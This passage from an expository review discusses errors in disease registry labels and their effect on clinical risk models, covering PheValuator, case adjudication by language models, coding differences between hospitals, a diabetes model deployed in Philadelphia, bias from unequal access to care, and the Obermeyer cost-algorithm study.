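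These probabilities replace the chart review. If someone who meets the case definition has a 0.8 probability of having the disease, that person counts as 0.8 of a true case and 0.2 of a false one. Adding up these fractions across the sample gives the definition's sensitivity, specificity and PPV. Most chart studies estimate only the PPV, because finding missed cases means reviewing many charts of people without a code.

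The first version of PheValuator gave PPVs that were too low. One likely reason is that its near-certain cases had many codes, so the model learned to recognize well-documented disease and gave milder cases low probabilities. *PheValuator 2.0* (Swerdel, Schuemie and colleagues, 2022) allowed the model to use the disease's own codes and added information about timing. Its estimates of PPV and specificity differed by less than 5% from those in published validation studies of 90 case definitions for 19 conditions.

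That accuracy would be enough for many uses of PPV, but not for estimating the specificity of a large registry such as Ontario's, where much smaller differences in specificity greatly change the estimated number of false cases. The probabilities could also serve as training labels, as Manuel and colleagues proposed for registries, but neither PheValuator study tested a risk model trained on them.

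Chaturvedi and colleagues used language models to date diagnoses from notes, but the models can also judge from a patient's records whether the patient has a disease. In *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication*, Schuemie, Ostropolets and colleagues (2025) gave them structured summaries of symptoms, diagnoses, tests and treatments. Software can extract these summaries from claims as well as hospital records. Across ten diseases, the models found 78 to 98% of the cases that human reviewers had confirmed, and they rejected 48 to 98% of the non-cases, depending on the model and the test set.

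GPT-4's results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When asked for a plain yes or no, it accepted nearly everyone with a diagnosis code, which would reproduce the registry's errors, and its specificity was 3.2%. Asking it to discuss the evidence and write a clinical summary raised specificity to 19.4%. A reminder that a diagnosis code alone is not sufficient raised it to 83.1%, while sensitivity fell from 97.5% to 81.9%.

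The main advantage of GPT-4 over manual review is that it can review many more cases. It reviewed 25,000 possible cases of rheumatoid arthritis for about $900, while manual review at a typical price would have cost $2.5 million. GPT-4 accepted 360 people as true cases, and the researchers used its decisions to estimate that an existing case definition had a PPV of 56.5% and a sensitivity of 93.0%. But no one checked those 25,000 decisions. If GPT-4 wrongly accepted 0.5% of the people without the disease, more than 120 of the 360 cases would be false.

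In more recent studies, language models have not consistently outperformed simpler methods. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy* (2026) tested a language model on records of possible eosinophilic esophagitis, an inflammation of the esophagus. In the validation set, every case the model identified was real, but it found only 75% of the real cases. Diagnosis codes alone found 86%, and 97% of the cases they identified were real. The sample was small, so the codes' higher detection rate could be due to chance.

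Human reviewers also disagree with each other, which limits how well any method can score against them. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models* (2025), a model extracted symptoms from hospital admission notes. Its agreement with a physician (kappa) was 0.69, compared with 0.73 between two physicians. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* (2026) found that several language models ranked 288 emergency visits about equally well but used different thresholds for a yes. A registry that switched models could therefore record a different number of cases from the same charts.

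In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.4, to check 439,812 labels derived from chest CT reports. The model's labels matched 96.4% of the existing ones. A radiologist judged the model correct in 72 of 97 general disagreements and in 91 of 99 about enlarged lymph nodes. If the 97 are typical, about 2.7% of all the labels were wrong in ways that the model could detect. A radiologist also labeled 100 randomly chosen reports from scratch. This comparison can reveal errors that the model and the original labels share, which a review of disagreements would miss. Majority votes among several language models came closest to the radiologist's labels.

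## Evidence from other hospitals, different patient groups and models in use

A model can score well on labels from its own registry and still fail where doctors record diseases differently. Recording can differ between hospitals. It can also differ between patients within one registry, because some people see doctors far more often than others.

### The same blood tests, different codes

Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, compared the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto with Stanford's children's hospital in California. They used electronic hospital records, not claims, from 59,298 admissions at SickKids and 24,639 at Stanford between 2018 and 2022. They chose seven conditions that a blood test can define so that they could label each admission twice, once from the test results and once from the diagnosis codes.

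After adjustment for age, the odds that an admission had the relevant code were higher at Stanford for every condition. They were 2.2 times as high for a low count of neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) and 18.4 times as high for high potassium. Labels based on test results differed less between hospitals, with odds ratios between 0.7 and 2.9. The table shows five of the conditions and uses the researchers' "moderate" threshold for the test results.

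| Condition | Test result, SickKids | Test result, Stanford | Code, SickKids | Code, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High potassium | 3.3% | 4.6% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Low platelets | 7.0% | 9.5% | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| Anemia | 28.7% | 38.3% | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| Acute kidney injury | 2.8% | 6.3% | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| Low neutrophils | 5.6% | 4.8% | 1.3% | 3.2% |

Low neutrophil counts were more common at SickKids according to test results but less common according to diagnosis codes, so differences in illness cannot explain the lower rate of coded diagnoses. Guo and colleagues suggest that coding practices may differ between the two countries, or that the hospitals' record systems process the data differently.

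Laboratory labels have problems too, because they depend on how often a hospital tests patients and how it defines "abnormal". SickKids did fewer tests per day in hospital, so it had fewer chances to find an abnormal result. High potassium was more common at SickKids by each hospital's own normal range (9.2% against 6.5%), but less common by the lowest threshold that the researchers applied to both hospitals (5.7% against 7.5%).

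Guo and colleagues did not train a model, but the recorded-risk formula gives an idea of what would happen if one were moved between the hospitals. At SickKids, 1,939 admissions had a potassium result past the moderate threshold and only 38 had the code, so the codes identified at most 2% of them. At Stanford the maximum was 31%. If both hospitals reached these maximums and entered no false codes, a child with a true risk of 10% would have a recorded risk of 3.1% at Stanford and 0.2% at SickKids.

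A model that had learned Stanford's codes perfectly would predict a 3.1% risk for this child. Tested against the codes at SickKids, it would seem to overstate the risk by a factor of about 16, although it understates the true risk by more than two thirds. Recalibrating it to the SickKids codes would lower the prediction to 0.2%, making it much less accurate. The AUC might not reveal the problem, because missed cases barely affect it when the outcome is rare and the errors are random.

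The missing codes at SickKids were probably not random. Guo and colleagues compared each hospital unit's rate of abnormal results with its rate of matching codes. At Stanford, units with more abnormal results also tended to have more codes, with rank correlations between 0.51 and 0.87 depending on the condition. At SickKids, the correlations were between 0.01 and 0.36. A model trained on the SickKids codes could therefore learn which units enter codes, and that would not help at another hospital.

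### A diabetes model moves to Philadelphia

When a model is used in a new health system, its inputs can change as much as its labels. In *Deploying machine learning models in clinical settings*, Brusini, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a model that looks for adults whose type 1 diabetes was first recorded as type 2. Over 40% of people who develop type 1 diabetes after the age of 30 are at first treated for type 2. The original model was built from national US electronic health records owned by IQVIA, a health data company that employs most of the study's authors. The researchers wanted to use it at HealthShare Exchange, which links the records of hospitals and clinics around Philadelphia.

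The researchers first had to change the model substantially. It had scored patients on the day of their first type 2 diagnosis, but linked records arrive too late for that, so they changed it to score patients every two months. They removed the diagnosing doctor's specialty from the inputs because the exchange rarely has it, and they matched several drug-coding systems and free-text entries to the national data.

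The researchers also changed the labels, counting a positive antibody test as type 1 diabetes and shortening the follow-up period from three years to two. They excluded examples in which the patient had no record of either type of diabetes during follow-up. They then retrained the redesigned model on the national data and tested it, rather than the original, in Philadelphia, alongside a version trained only on Philadelphia data.

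| Tested on Philadelphia records | Trained on national data | Trained on Philadelphia data |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.751 | 0.774 |
| PPV at a sensitivity of 5% | 25.5% | 35.4% |
| PPV at a sensitivity of 10% | 14.6% | 18.3% |

Only 0.56% of the examples were positive, so a PPV of 25.5% is about 46 times what choosing patients at random would give. But at that setting the model misses 95% of the positive examples. The confidence intervals for the PPVs of the two versions overlap, and Brusini and colleagues question whether local retraining would always be worth the cost.

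The Philadelphia records were much less complete than the national ones. Insulin prescriptions appeared in 69.5% of the positive examples nationally but in only 23.4% in Philadelphia, probably in large part because about a quarter of the 50 facilities that supply most of the exchange's diagnoses share no medication records. The national version relied more on insulin prescriptions and HbA1c results, while the local version relied more on diagnosis records and weight. Some of the local version's advantage may therefore come from learning which data Philadelphia's facilities record.

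The labels also contain the mistake the model is supposed to find. If a patient with type 1 diabetes is recorded as having type 2 and no doctor corrects the record, the label is wrong too. A model that flags this patient is right, but the evaluation counts a false positive, so the true PPV could be higher than the published one. Stray type 1 codes could make it lower. The researchers have begun a prospective study at two health care organizations in the exchange. If clinicians there test the flagged patients, the study could show how many of them have type 1 diabetes, but not how many patients with type 1 the model misses.

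### People with little access to care

Rarely seeing a doctor can leave a person both undiagnosed and with a low predicted risk. If Helen had not seen a doctor since 2006, her observation window would contain no glucose tests and no diagnoses of related conditions, so a model would probably give her a low risk. Her target window would contain no diabetes claim, so her label would be "no". The model's evaluation would count the low prediction as correct even if her fasting glucose was 7.4.

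Checking calibration separately for people who receive little care does not solve the problem if the outcomes still come from the registry. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people have the same true risk of developing diabetes within a year, and the registry has no false cases but finds 90% of new cases in one group and 50% in the other.

| | Regular care | Little care |
|---|---|---|
| People who develop diabetes | 200 | 200 |
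| New cases in the registry | 180 | 100 |
| Average predicted risk | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Recorded risk | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| True risk | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The model looks perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it understates the true risk by a tenth in one and by half in the other. Researchers could detect the error by testing a random 3,000 people from each group for diabetes at the end of the year, whether or not they had seen a doctor. They would expect to find about 60 new cases in each group, compared with predictions of 54 in the first and 30 in the second.

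Chen and colleagues point out that Canada's national health databases do not record race or ethnicity. Predictions for specific racial or ethnic groups therefore cannot be checked there, even against registry labels.

Risk models probably understate the risk for poorer patients. According to *Bias in medical AI*, these patients receive fewer tests for certain diseases and are more likely to get care at several institutions, which may keep separate records. Frequent care can cause the opposite error, and the higher rate of false diabetes diagnoses among German women may be an example.

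In *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, Zink, Luan and Chen (2024) studied access to care directly, using data from All of Us, a US research program whose volunteers answer surveys and share their electronic health records. *Nature Health* published the study in 2026 as *Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction*. The 2024 preprint covers 134,513 people, of whom 43% reported trouble affording care in the previous year and 35% reported delaying it. Many reported both. The researchers used the term "standard care" for the 46% who reported neither.

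The researchers first compared the conditions people reported with those in their health records. For 29 of 37 conditions, the diagnosis was missing more often from the records of people who had trouble getting care. Among people who reported high blood pressure, for instance, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of those who had trouble getting care and 41% of the standard-care group. Many diagnoses were missing in both groups, probably in part because the records came only from clinics in the program. Some people may also have reported conditions they did not have.

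The researchers then trained a model on 52,046 people with no record of type 2 diabetes, using two years of health records to predict whether a diagnosis would appear in the next two. The overall AUC was 0.754. It was lower for people with cost problems or delayed care, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Sensitivity differed more:

| Access to care | Average age | Recorded new diabetes | Sensitivity |
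|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58 | 0.6% | 66.4% |
| Cost problems | 50 | 0.7% | 58.2% |
| Delayed | 45 | 0.7% | 57.0% |

The evidence for these differences is weaker than the preprint's confidence intervals suggest. The intervals extend less than one percentage point in either direction, but the percentages in the table imply only about 130 to 160 new cases in each group. A standard formula gives a margin of about eight points for groups of that size.

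Age could also explain part of the gap. Younger people usually have lower predicted risks, so if the researchers used one cut-off for everyone, it would find a smaller share of the cases in a younger group even with complete records. It would also wrongly flag a smaller share of healthy people, which is consistent with the slightly higher specificity in the two groups with less access.

When Zink and colleagues added self-reported conditions to the model's inputs, sensitivity in the group with cost problems rose from 58.2% to 69.4%. They concluded that missing data had caused part of the gap. However, the survey included type 2 diabetes, and the preprint does not mention leaving it out of the inputs. The study excluded people with diabetes in their health records, but not those who reported it only in the survey. Someone diagnosed at a clinic outside the program could therefore count as a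 new case when a clinic in the program first recorded the disease. The survey answer would help the model predict that record without helping it predict who develops diabetes.

Zink and colleagues could not check the outcome labels. The sensitivity of 57.0% was calculated only among people whose diabetes a doctor had recorded, and would probably be lower if undiagnosed cases were included. *A composite socioeconomic deprivation index from All of Us survey data*, which uses data from the same program, states that its models describe diagnosis rather than disease, and that this could bias results for people who face barriers to care.

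### A correctly recorded but badly chosen outcome

A model can also be unfair to people who receive little care even when its labels contain no recording errors. The best-known example is a commercial model that US health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The model used one year's insurance claims to predict the next year's medical costs, without race as an input.

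Its cost predictions were about equally well calibrated for both groups. Among patients with the median score, Black patients later had average costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, reached by only the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. With the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers to care and unequal treatment by the health system. Removing the difference in health at equal scores would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

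The researchers described the costs as "well measured", so checking every claim for mistakes would not have solved the problem. The model predicted spending, but the program was meant for people with the greatest health needs. A missed diabetes case is a different kind of error. Diabetes is the right outcome to predict, but that person's status is recorded wrongly, and a chart review or blood test could correct it.

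A person with undiagnosed diabetes whom a registry records as not having the disease can be an example of either a label error or a poorly chosen outcome. Redefining the outcome as "diagnosed diabetes" makes the label correct. But diagnosis may be the wrong outcome for a program meant to reach everyone at risk, and the model still fails to identify this person.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same patients to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Chronic conditions are a better measure of need, but they come from recorded diagnoses, which can be incomplete for people who receive little care. Blood pressure and laboratory results also indicated greater need among Black patients, who had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes at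 the same risk score.

*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) argues that comparing the scores with linked claims and clinical data, separately for each group, would have revealed the problem before the model was used. A newer method, AEquity, may help researchers choose between outcomes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that AEquity identified the least biased of three outcomes in this example using data from 1,024 patients. Choosing the least biased outcome would not correct errors that all the outcomes share, such as diagnoses missing from every record.

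### Current models and guidance

Models used to set payments still usually predict cost. Medicare uses claims to predict patients' costs and adjusts its payments accordingly. Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, trained a new model to predict costs over one year from the same data as the existing formula. Cost is a more reasonable outcome for setting payments than it was for selecting patients. But if a group has received too little care, payments based on its past costs could help keep its care inadequate.

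Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, used data on 4.4 million people to test two ways of making spending predictions fairer. One adds constraints when fitting the risk adjustment formula, and the other adjusts the formula's predictions afterwards. Both met the study's targets for fair spending on minority racial and ethnic groups without making the payment system less accurate overall. The study does not address errors in the diagnosis codes.

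A widely used model can still be inaccurate. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which relies on electronic health records, before anyone had evaluated it independently. In a later test on 38,455 hospital stays, the model had an AUC of 0.63 and a sensitivity of 33%, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Differences in how hospitals record sepsis are one of several possible reasons for this poor performance.

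TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what researchers should report in studies of prediction models, and PROBAST+AI is a tool for assessing the quality and risk of bias of those studies. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* reports that PROBAST+AI has 34 questions, 16 about developing a model and 18 about evaluating it. Both parts cover the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. The outcome questions concern its definition, measurement and timing, according to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*.

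These are the right topics for a registry label, but a study can cover all three without reporting how many labels are wrong. For example, it might define the outcome as a first entry in the Ontario Diabetes Database, give the two-claim rule and cite the 2002 chart review. Readers would still not know the PPV among new cases, how late the recorded dates are, or whether errors are more common in people who rarely see a doctor.
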